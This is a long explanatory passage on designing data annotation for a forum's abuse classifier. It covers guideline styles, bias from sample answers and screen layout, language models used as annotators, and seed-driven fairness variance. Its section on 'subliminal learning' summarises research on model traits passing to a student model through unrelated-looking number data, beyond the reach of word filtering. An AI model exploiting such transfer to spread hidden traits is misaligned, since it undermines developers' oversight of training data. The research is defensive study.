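But if the forum takes a majority vote among five people it happened to hire, it adopts their standard without having chosen it. Coyne distinguishes two other roles for annotators in which disagreement is worth keeping. They may provide evidence of what a community thinks, in which case a 70-to-30 split is the finding and keeping only the majority label discards it. Or they may have some authority to decide on the community's behalf, but Coyne thinks this requires random or representative selection, so the five hired workers don't have it.

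Keeping the disagreement also has practical benefits. A classifier that predicts how divided people are can send the divided cases to a human moderator and handle only the clear ones automatically. The forum can later change how much objection is enough to remove a comment, whereas if it had stored only majority labels, it would have to pay for new ones.

Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each. The meaning of a dialect word is a question of fact, so the forum should ask people who know the dialect and correct the other annotators. Whether a threat breaks the rules is a question of policy, so the forum's managers can set one standard. How offensive users find a sarcastic remark about religion is a question about the community, so the forum should ask a varied group and keep the proportion who gave each answer, even if it later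 sets a single threshold for removal.

The forum can do most of this within its budget of 2,000 labels. It could hire ten people instead of five, at least three of them fluent in the dialect, and give each of them 200 comments. All ten would label the same 50 comments, half of them in the dialect, and each would label another 150 of their own. This covers 1,550 different comments instead of 2,000, but the forum could calculate agreement for the first time, spot a very strict or lenient annotator, and see whether the dialect speakers disagree with the rest. Fifty shared comments are too few to measure small differences between people, but enough to reveal a word that seven annotators call an insult and three recognise as a greeting.

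## Writing the guidelines and designing the labelling screen

If seven of the forum's ten annotators call a dialect word an insult and three call it a greeting, the forum's guidelines can impose one standard or invite each annotator's own view. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach "prescriptive" and the second "descriptive".

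### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

Prescriptive guidelines suit an organisation that wants a model to apply its policy consistently, as most moderation systems must. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends them for that purpose. Descriptive guidelines suit research into what people find hateful, or a check on whether users would accept a model's decisions. These guidelines turn labelling into a kind of survey, and a representative survey needs dozens or hundreds of annotators per comment, far more than the forum has.

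The choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines also determines how the forum can handle disagreements between annotators. Under prescriptive guidelines, it can check whether an annotator misapplied a rule or the rules don't cover the case. Disagreements under descriptive guidelines mix mistakes with differences in values, as soft labels do.

To test how much the guidelines matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 crowd workers in the UK into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets, all of which had split earlier annotators two to one. The first group answered whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful. The second answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition (abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members). Fleiss' kappa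 in this table is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group agreed with one another no more than the people who had given their own opinions. An organisation that gives its annotators one sentence of guidance and asks them to be objective will probably get personal opinions that look like applications of a policy.

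Many existing datasets fall between descriptive and prescriptive. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets on abuse and rated three as strongly descriptive and two as strongly prescriptive. The other six leaned one way or followed neither approach clearly.

Prescriptive guidelines can also be built around the wrong question. Annotators might be asked whether a comment contains a slur, which is a question of fact, when the model will have to judge whether the comment breaks the forum's rule on slurs. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras et al., 2023) found that people label the same items differently depending on which kind of question they are asked, and that training a model on the factual labels and then using it to judge violations added a notable error. If the forum wants to know which comments break its rules, it should ask annotators that question directly.

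### How a definition decides a borderline comment

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) discusses this tweet: "I'm not sexist but female comedians just are not funny!" The tweet is abusive if the forum's rule counts any insult to a group defined by gender, but acceptable if the rule requires incitement to hatred or violence. Annotators who correctly applied different rules would therefore give it opposite labels.

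Both rules are reasonable, and both have precedents. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, quote a Facebook definition based on a "direct attack" on people for characteristics such as sex. They also quote Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence and covers only national, racial or religious hatred. A remark about women that did not incite discrimination, hostility or violence would therefore fall outside Article 20 on both grounds.

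Khurana and colleagues list five things that a definition should settle:

- which groups count as targets
- whether a socially dominant group can be a target
- whether it matters who is speaking
- what kind of reference to the group the text must contain
- which possible consequences count

The speaker could matter here, because the same remark from an influential critic might damage women's careers. None of the 20 English datasets that Khurana and colleagues reviewed specifies whether the speaker matters, and seven don't specify the consequences.

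In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such choices in a controlled experiment. They gave 354 Americans randomly chosen definitions of four kinds of media bias and had each person rate six news articles from 1 to 6. For "linguistic bias", a definition about slanted word choice produced an average rating of 3.77, and one about demeaning labels produced 2.97. For political bias, the largest gap between definitions was only 0.19. In three of the four categories, the definition mattered most for articles with middling ratings, which are also the hardest for a classifier to judge.

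Annotators found all the definitions about equally clear, so asking them whether they understood the instructions would not have exposed the problem. Longer definitions made little difference, but they only elaborated on the same idea and lacked the rules for difficult cases that detailed guidelines can include.

### Bias from sample answers

Examples often help annotators more than explanations do. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, had 864 annotators mark surgical instruments in 14,040 images, using one of three sets of instructions. Longer text, even with counterexamples and advice on unusual cases, did not reduce severe errors. Adding sample pictures to the longer text cut severe errors by 14% to 52%, depending on the company or platform that supplied the annotators. Text may well be better at explaining rules about language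 than at describing the outline of an instrument, but few annotators would want guidelines without examples.

The drawback is that annotators copy the examples. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language benchmarks for which crowd workers wrote questions or other items after reading 6 to 19 samples. They identified the most common word pattern in each benchmark's samples and searched the collected data for it. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the samples and 60.5% of what the workers wrote. In Quoref, a dataset about working out who or what a phrase refers to, about 36% of the samples and about 59% of the workers' questions began with "What is the name" or something close to it.

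These averages overstate the influence of the samples, because some of the patterns are ordinary English. For one science dataset the pattern was "What" followed by a verb such as "is" or "does", which would be common in science questions anyway. A small experiment by Parmar and colleagues gives a fairer estimate. They asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples. With samples, 68% of the students' questions about the duration of events contained "How long", compared with 38% without. For the Quoref task, the share of questions asking for a name rose from 8% without samples to 32% with them.

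The researchers then fine-tuned models on seven of the benchmarks, first using only training items that contained the pattern and then using all the training items. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100 on test items with and without the pattern.

| Training items | Model size | Test items with the pattern | Test items without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with the pattern | Smaller | 55.9 | 42.2 |
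| Only those with the pattern | Larger | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| All | Smaller | 56.4 | 52.4 |
| All | Larger | 54.8 | 53.4 |

Models trained only on items with the pattern scored much lower on items without it. The gap was largest on DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers, where the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8. Training on all the items removed that gap.

Larger models seem to depend less on the pattern, but the table exaggerates their advantage because the larger-model rows leave out DROP. Without DROP, the smaller models' scores in the first row would be about 52.6 and 44.0. In BART, a second family of models, size made almost no difference once the researchers trained on everything.

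The test items came from the same workers as the training items, so they contain the same patterns and inflate the overall score. On Quoref, the smaller model trained on all the data scored 86.7 on questions with the pattern and 73.1 on questions without it. About 60% of the test questions have the pattern, so the overall score is about 81. If only 8% had it, as in the questions that students wrote without samples, the score would be about 74. The questions without the pattern may also just be harder, as with Gururangan and colleagues' results.

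Every annotator has read the same samples, so holding out one person's work won't expose the habit they share. Adding more samples may not help. In five benchmarks, most of which used more samples than average, the pattern was more common in the collected data than in the samples. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each annotator a different random selection from a varied and growing pool, and checking for repeated wording during collection.

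Their results apply most directly to organisations whose annotators write demonstrations. Parmar and colleagues didn't test annotators who only choose labels, as the forum's do. Still, if every dialect comment in the guidelines is an example of abuse, annotators could easily conclude that the dialect itself is a sign of abuse. The forum should pair each abusive dialect example with an acceptable one that uses similar words.

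### The effect of the screen layout

Labels can change even when the definitions and samples stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators in the United States to five screen designs. Every group read the same tutorial and labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Each annotator labelled at most 50 tweets, and three annotators labelled each tweet in each design.

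| Design | Order of the questions | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

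Design D produced a quarter more hate speech labels than design A, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. In a dataset of 2,000 labels, a shift of that size would change at least 134 of them. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the margin of error when comparing two designs is roughly 2.5 points if the within-annotator correlation is 0.05, as assumed earlier for the forum. The 1.4-point difference between B and C is less certain, although Kern and colleagues report it as statistically significant.

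The experiment doesn't show why the designs produced different results. Annotators using design A may have ticked the first suitable box and moved on, or seeing both categories together may have led them to distinguish them more sharply. In designs D and E, annotators may have tired before the second round. Kern and colleagues acknowledge that they should have included a version of A with the boxes in reverse order.

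They then fine-tuned BERT on each design's labels for 2,250 of the tweets, repeating the training with ten random seeds, and tested the models on the other 750 tweets. The models' predictions differed between designs, with Krippendorff's alpha for each pair of designs ranging from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech and from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language. These differences can't be attributed to the design alone, because each group also consisted of different people. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed to compare models trained on labels from two groups that used the same design.

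The design used to collect the training labels hardly changed the models' measured accuracy. When the test labels came from all five designs, balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative cases equal weight, ranged from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech and from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language. Models also did no better on test labels collected with the same design as their training labels. They should have if each design had a strong and distinctive effect on its model's predictions. The effect on a model of this size was therefore probably modest compared with the ordinary disagreement among annotators.

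Two classifiers with similar balanced accuracy can flag very different shares of comments, which users would notice. Suppose one classifier catches 80% of abusive comments and wrongly flags 40% of acceptable ones, while another catches 60% and wrongly flags 20%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 70%. On a forum where 10% of comments are abusive, the first flags 44% of all comments and the second 24%. The forum should compare how many comments its candidate classifiers flag, as well as how accurate they are.

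Every model also tended to score worse on offensive language and better on hate speech when the test labels came from design A. Two organisations could therefore report different accuracy for the same classifier just because they had arranged their labelling screens differently.

Inviting annotators' own views doesn't avoid these effects. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, asked 104 people for their own readings of deliberately ambiguous posts. Before labelling, some talked to a chatbot about their experiences, and it turned the conversation into a short personal narrative for them to consult. This group called 17.3% of posts "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5% in the group that went straight to labelling, and agreed with one another less. The conversation may have helped people notice harm they would otherwise have missed, or it may have hinted at what the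 researchers hoped to find.

Annotators also react to what they have just read. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of very subjective texts. That is one person's impression, but the forum can easily guard against such effects by shuffling the comments separately for each annotator. The effects then become random variation instead of pushing the scores of the same comments in the same direction every time.

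### Piloting, recording and publishing

Before anyone drafts a definition, the forum should write down how it will use the classifier. A sentence such as "comments that break our rule on personal attacks go to a moderator" is enough to show that the guidelines should be prescriptive. The definition can also be broad, because a moderator will check each flagged comment. Automatic removal would call for a narrower definition.

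Next, the forum should draft the rules and a varied pool of sample answers, then try them out. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a pilot on about 50 items that exposed ambiguities and missing rules before the main labelling began. The forum may need more than one pilot round. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators struggled to separate speech against autistic people from speech against disabled people in general. The researchers changed the definitions in the fourth round, and the annotators eventually helped design a simpler scheme with two labels.

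A pilot of one version can reveal confusion, but measuring the influence of the labelling instrument (the guidelines, wording, question order and layout together) takes at least two versions and the same comments. The forum already plans to have all ten annotators label 50 shared comments, and it can use these. For each version it should calculate

shift = share labelled abusive with version 1 − share labelled abusive with version 2

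once for the dialect comments and once for the others. If adding a glossary lowers the share from 60% to 35% among dialect comments and leaves the rest unchanged, annotators had been misreading the dialect, or the glossary is too lenient. Fluent speakers should read the comments whose labels changed and decide which it was, because the shift itself doesn't reveal which version is right.

Such a small pilot will detect only large shifts. Suppose five people use each version, about 30% of the labels are "abusive", and the within-annotator correlation is again 0.05. The margin of error on the overall shift is then about 15 percentage points. If everyone labels 25 comments with each version, and half the annotators get the two sets of comments swapped between versions, each person's strictness largely cancels out and the margin falls to about 8 points. This design works for layouts but not for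 definitions, since people may keep applying the first definition they read when they use the second. Even this design could miss a difference as large as the 6.7 points Kern and colleagues found.

Two versions also can't show the full range of possible shifts, a limit that *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) points out for language models used as annotators. If the forum has no good reason to prefer one layout, it can vary the layout during the real labelling, as Kern and colleagues suggest, so that one design's quirks don't affect every label. It should assign the layouts at random, as it does the comments.

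The forum should store the version of the guidelines and screen that the annotator used with every label. Suppose it adds a rule about a dialect greeting after 800 comments have been labelled. The earlier labels then follow a different standard from the later ones, and the classifier will learn a mixture of the two. With a record of each revision, the forum can find the earlier comments that contain the greeting and pay to have only those labelled again.

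People who reuse a dataset can rarely check any of this. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-research papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers had released the guidelines for only 34.1% of the tasks and reported training the annotators for 18.7%. These figures may be too high, because the search favoured papers that emphasised human annotation. Rädsch and colleagues found that the organisers of 76% of recent competitions registered with a leading medical-imaging society reported no labelling instructions, although the society requests them on its reporting form.

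Asking a dataset's makers for the labelling instructions may not help either. Chang, Ferroni and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking Like an Annotator*, tried to obtain them for three major image datasets, COCO, ADE20K and OpenImages, and failed each time. They also describe a dataset whose annotators were told not to label vehicles outside the drivable area. Anyone without the instructions would take those missing labels for mistakes. The forum should publish its guidelines, sample answers and screenshots, with the revision history, alongside the labels so that later users don't have to guess.

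## Using a language model as the annotator

The forum could give its guidelines to a language model instead of ten people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, a test of models as annotators of hate speech, labelling 3,000 tweets three times with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost $12.33. At that price, labelling the forum's 2,000 comments once would cost about $3.

The drawback is that a model is close to being a single annotator. Ten people make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out. A model that takes a dialect greeting for an insult will probably do so in nearly every comment that contains the greeting. All 2,000 labels then belong to one cluster. With the within-annotator correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, the effective sample size for estimating the rate of abuse is

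2,000 / (1 + 1,999 × 0.05) ≈ 20

compared with 183 for ten people who label 200 comments each.

Language models are good at some kinds of labelling, but labelling abuse is harder for them. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites studies in which models matched or outperformed crowd workers on fairly objective tasks, such as finding names in a text.

### The same model with a different prompt

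*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* reuses the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment on screen design. Seven models labelled each tweet for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, with three runs of each. The designs all used the same definitions but differed in whether the model answered the two questions together or separately, saw one tweet or six at a time, and had to state its confidence.

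Median agreement was 0.91 between runs of the same design (Fleiss' kappa), 0.76 between designs (Cohen's kappa), and 0.54 between the models and the majority of human annotators. Running one prompt several times therefore makes a model look very consistent, but can't show whether another reasonable prompt would change the labels. Across the 84 combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. The average was 18.6% for GPT-5.4 and 39.8% for the older GPT-4o-mini.

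The combined choice of model and design produced a design effect of 76.7 for offensive language and 110.6 for hate speech. This means that 3,000 labels from one arbitrary combination of model and design estimate the share of hate speech about as well as 27 independent labels would. The implied within-annotator correlation is about 0.04, close to the value assumed for the forum.

People are also sensitive to the design, but less so than the models. The models' standard deviation between designs was 5.60 percentage points for offensive language and 5.72 for hate speech, compared with 3.31 and 2.70 for people across the five screen designs that Kern and colleagues gave them. The comparison is slightly unfair, because some of the models' designs asked for confidence and none of the people's did. In the six designs that didn't ask for it, the models' figures were 4.63 and 5.13, or 1.4 and 1.9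 times the human ones.

Testing a layout on people won't predict its effect on a model. Asking people about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets they called offensive by 6.0 percentage points, while asking models about both together, with offensive language first, raised it by 2.7 points. Showing a model six tweets at a time cut the cost by about 76%, but it raised the share of tweets labeled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four.

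The models' stated confidence predicted their own consistency better than it predicted agreement with humans. On average, it differed by 16 to 22 points from the actual rate of agreement with an individual human annotator, and by 5 to 6 points from the rate of agreement with the same model under another design. Asking for confidence also changed the labels, raising the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 points. Although a model can be consistently wrong about a label it is confident in, low confidence was still a useful warning for some models. For GPT-5.4, it identified the tweets whose labels changed between designs with an AUC of 0.93.

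### Errors that lean one way

Models often make errors that follow a pattern, and the pattern differs between models. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) audited three small open-weight models for social-desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that seems most proper. The models labelled tweets for six tasks under four prompts. With a neutral prompt, Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. On the hate speech task, Mistral missed few hateful tweets but wrongly flagged 60.4% of the rest.

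Of the 500 tweets, 215 (43.0%) were hate speech. Mistral's labels gave an estimate of 75.2%, and Qwen's gave 70.6%. Zephyr's estimate was exactly 43.0%, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. It missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 others, so someone who checked only the total would have thought it was accurate.

All three models also made opinions look more neutral than they were. Of 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% opposed it, but Zephyr labeled only 27.9% as opposed, and the other two models labeled 43.9% each. Telling Mistral to be safe and fair lowered its figure to 37.1%, while letting it reason first raised it to 53.9%. Kotte suspects that the models' safety and preference training caused the errors, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. The study covers one political topic and models far weaker than the current best, so the direction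 of the errors may differ with other topics or models.

Instructions can create a similar bias. For *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled Bengali social media comments, with instructions to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when unsure. The models missed 79% of hateful comments and 75% of sarcastic ones, measured against a human-calibrated reference. The instruction is a likely cause, though sarcasm is hard to recognise anyway.

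The four models often agreed with one another, but their agreement on sarcasm was no better than chance (Fleiss' kappa was about −0.001). Two annotators who each call a random 2% of comments sarcastic would agree on 96% of comments. The forum should therefore let the model mark a comment as unclear, so that a person can read it, instead of using a rule such as "if unsure, choose acceptable".

There is less evidence that models consistently side with one demographic group. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) compared three models with human annotators on four datasets. The probability that a model agreed with an annotator stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group, and the favoured group changed from dataset to dataset. Disagreement among the human annotators predicted model agreement much better than demographic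 group did. The groups were broad, such as white and non-white, so the results don't rule out a problem with one dialect. Within each dataset, the three models mostly leaned towards the same groups, so a panel of several models may be less varied than it looks.

Asking one model to play ten different people also doesn't replace a varied panel. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026), 17 models labelled hate speech while the prompt assigned them identities such as "Male" or "Female". Their labels could change with the identity, and larger models were not reliably more consistent. A change in label doesn't show that the new label matches what people in that group would say. Brown and colleagues cite a study in which simulated people's political opinions varied much less than those of the real population.

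### Wrong conclusions about groups

Errors like these can make groups appear to differ when they do not. Suppose 10% of comments are abusive, both among those written in the dialect and among the rest, and a model catches 80% of the abuse in each group. If it wrongly flags 18% of acceptable dialect comments and 6% of other acceptable comments, it will label 24.2% of dialect comments abusive and 13.4% of the rest. The forum would conclude that dialect speakers are abusive almost twice as often as other users.

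In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's labels lead to a different conclusion than the original labels, most of which were made by people. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 social-science tasks, then compared the conclusions for 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts.

| Source of labels | Wrong conclusions overall | Found a false difference | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference |
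|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. Random labels rarely produced a false difference, but GPT-4o's labels produced one in about a quarter of the cases with no real difference, so its errors must have been related to the groups.

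These rates overstate the danger somewhat. A result that moves from just below the threshold for statistical significance to just above it counts as wrong, and errors were most common near that threshold. The models are also well behind those available in late 2026. But accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 96% still led to wrong ones 16% of the time.

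Human labels prevented some of these errors. With 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model labels, the rate of false differences was about 10%. Combining human and model labels without a correction raised it to 30% or more. Statistical corrections based on a human-labelled sample lowered it to roughly the rate for human labels alone, but they missed many more real differences than the uncorrected combination. Even with 1,000 human labels alone, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, because small samples also miss real differences.

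### Training a classifier on a model's labels

A classifier fine-tuned on model-made labels learns the labelling model's mistakes along with its correct answers. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on labels from a small Qwen model and compared the results with training on the datasets' original labels. On film reviews, a simple task, accuracy fell by less than one point. This table gives results for three other tasks, as F1 scores averaged over the categories so that rare ones count equally:

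| Task | Original labels | Qwen's labels | Qwen's labels, with human ones where they were unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product categories | 96.2 | 92.9 | 95.2 |
| Positions in political manifestos | 79.4 | 60.6 | 78.0 |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 75.2 | 56.5 | 74.1 |

Both Qwen and the classifiers trained on its labels did worst on rare categories. These classifiers also varied more between training runs than classifiers trained on the original labels. On the manifestos, five runs gave the same answer for 82% of texts after training on the original labels, and for 30% after training on Qwen's.

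More data does not solve this. Let P be the true probabilities of the labels for each text, Q the probabilities with which the labelling model assigns them, and R the classifier's predictions. Lu and Smith split the classifier's expected error into two parts:

error ≈ distance from P to Q + average distance from Q to R

Labelling more comments reduces the second part, because the classifier gets better at imitating the labelling model. It leaves the first part unchanged, which would explain why accuracy stopped improving early in their experiments.

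The last column of the table shows a remedy that worked fairly well. Lu and Smith labelled each text several times with different examples in the prompt, and used a human label wherever the model's answer changed. Replacing the labels Qwen was least certain about helped much less. On the tweets, neither method made the classifier more stable between runs.

The test labels should come from people, or the classifier will get credit for reproducing the labelling model's mistakes.

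### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They remove any answer that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names "cat" as its favourite animal much more often than before.

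A linear model shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose the student has weights w, and the teacher has the same weights plus a small change d that produces the trait. On an input x, their outputs differ by dᵀx. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of (dᵀx)x. The movement in the direction of d is proportional to (dᵀx)², which is never negative. So no input can move the student away from the trait, even if x is only a list of numbers. In deep networks with different starting weights, the same weight may have a different function in each network, so training the student to match the teacher on numbers need not affect its answers about animals.

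A shared base model helps a great deal but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
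|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass between different models when the training prompts cover many subjects.

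The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the rank of the LoRA matrices and disappeared with full fine-tuning, and they did not see it in Llama 3.1. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% without them. The untuned model's rate was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues found the effect with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so it doesn't require LoRA.

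An annotator's labels contain much less information than written text, but they may be enough to pass on its preferences. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge model that favoured one animal scored them. Training on the scores shifted the student towards the judge's favoured animal in 17 of 48 set-ups. The shifts were small, on the order of a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of a different model family.

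As with emergent misalignment, hidden traits matter less for the forum's classifier than for a chatbot fine-tuned on a model's answers or preferences. The chatbot's developer can lower the risk by getting those answers or preferences from a model in a different family, but removing suspicious words from the data will not be enough.

### Choosing human, model or mixed labels

Human labels are the best choice when the dataset is small and the question is subjective. The forum can already afford 2,000 human labels, so replacing its annotators with a model would save some money but lose at least nine independent opinions. Model labels make more sense for large amounts of text and fairly objective questions. When labelling abuse, a model is most useful for the easy comments in a much larger set.

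Every model-labelled dataset needs a human check, and the size of the check depends on what it has to detect. Kotte recommends 50 to 100 human labels, spread across the categories. That is enough to reject a model that wrongly flags 60% of acceptable comments, since the margin of error with 50 acceptable comments is about 14 points. Measuring a gap between groups takes more labels. If the false positive rates are actually 18% for the dialect and 6% for other comments, the margin of error on the 12-point gap is about 12.5 points with 50 acceptable comments from each group, and about 6 points with 200. Since about 10% of comments are abusive, the forum would need to label around 220 from each group to get 200 acceptable ones.

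| Labels | When to use them | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Small datasets, subjective questions, all test sets | About 50 comments that every annotator labels |
| Model | Large datasets, fairly objective questions | 50 to 100 labels to reject a bad model; about 220 per group to measure a gap |
| Mixed | Large datasets with some difficult cases | The same check, plus a human label wherever the model's answers change |

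For the mixed approach, the forum should label every comment under several prompt designs and send people the comments whose labels change. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, about 15% of GPT-5.4's labels changed at least once across the 12 designs, compared with 20% to 38% for most of the other models. If about 15% of the forum's labels also changed, it could use 440 of its 2,000 human labels for the check and the remaining 1,560 for the unstable cases among roughly 10,000 comments.

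The check must include comments on which the model never changed its answer, because a model that consistently misread the dialect would give the same wrong answer each time. The forum should draw these comments at random within each group, and the people labelling them should not see the model's answers. At least some of the labellers must read the dialect well. If the check reveals a gap, people should label all the dialect comments, which at 4% of 10,000 would be only about 400.

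## Training the model: random variation and methods that reduce bias

Once its labels are ready, the forum can fine-tune a classifier in a few minutes, then fine-tune a second one with a different random seed. The two classifiers will probably be about equally accurate, but they may classify text in the dialect quite differently.

This is possible because a small group hardly affects overall accuracy. Out of 10,000 typical comments on the forum, about 360 are acceptable comments in the dialect. Suppose one classifier wrongly flags 18% of these and another wrongly flags 8%, and both make the same mistakes elsewhere. The first makes 36 more mistakes, so their accuracy differs by only 0.36 percentage points, while their gaps in false positive rate differ by 10 points.

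### How much the seed changes

Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned 14 language models on two datasets of toxic comments, using several seeds. They defined the fairness gap as the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR between comments that mention a topic, such as religion, and comments that don't. On the smaller dataset, DeBERTa-large's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but its fairness gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, so the seed alone could make it one of the most or least fair models in the study. On the larger dataset, the gap varied by 0.05 at most.

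Those models are old, but *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, September 2026) found a similar problem in speech recognition. The study fine-tuned a speech model six times on 460 hours of clean read speech, changing only the seed. The model made the most errors on Black speakers, and its word error rate for them differed by 4.68 percentage points between the best and worst runs. That spread was 2.7 times as wide as the 1.76-point interval that a single run would have produced, because such intervals cover only the variation from the choice of test recordings.

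An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed this. On new recordings of the same kind as the training data, the six runs differed by 0.04 points. The run that did best on those recordings did worst on Common Voice, a more varied collection.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of this kind of variation to the order of the training examples. They trained small networks on census records and face photographs, 50 times with a fixed order and 50 times with fixed starting weights. When predicting income, runs with the same order had gaps between groups that rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 for runs with the same starting weights but different orders.

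The order of the training examples matters because the most recent ones strongly influence the finished model, and predictions for the smallest groups change most easily. Women with high incomes were the smallest group in the income data, and the model changed its predictions for them almost twice as often as for any other group. In the forum example, suppose each training step uses 32 comments. The last ten steps then include an average of 8 of the 50 acceptable dialect comments, but they could easily include 4 in one run and 12 in another.

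A developer can also change the gap deliberately by choosing the order of the training examples. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished models for one more pass through the same data, with a balanced mix of examples at the end. This reduced the gap about as much as established methods do. An unbalanced mix at the end widened the gap, with little effect on overall performance.

More data can reduce the effect of the random seed, but not reliably. Ginjala and colleagues found that the effect grew between 100 and 460 hours of speech, but was much smaller with 960 hours of more varied speech. Training for three passes instead of one did not reduce it. In the cross-tuning experiments on text-generating models, Itzhak and colleagues found that some cognitive biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, although averaging over seeds still revealed a pattern.

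### Accurate models that disagree

Two runs can have the same accuracy and the same gap but still disagree about individual comments. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) measures this by the share of cases on which at least two models disagree. It proves that if each of m models is wrong on a fraction ε of cases, this share can reach mε, capped at 100%, even when every model is equally accurate for both groups. In the worst case, ten classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of comments could therefore disagree about every comment.

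Real models usually make many of the same mistakes. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), all the models agreed on nearly 70% of cases, and most disagreements were over cases near the decision threshold. For the people in those cases, the prediction still depends on which model is used. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports the same problem in medicine, where changing the random seed can change a model's predictions for some patients.

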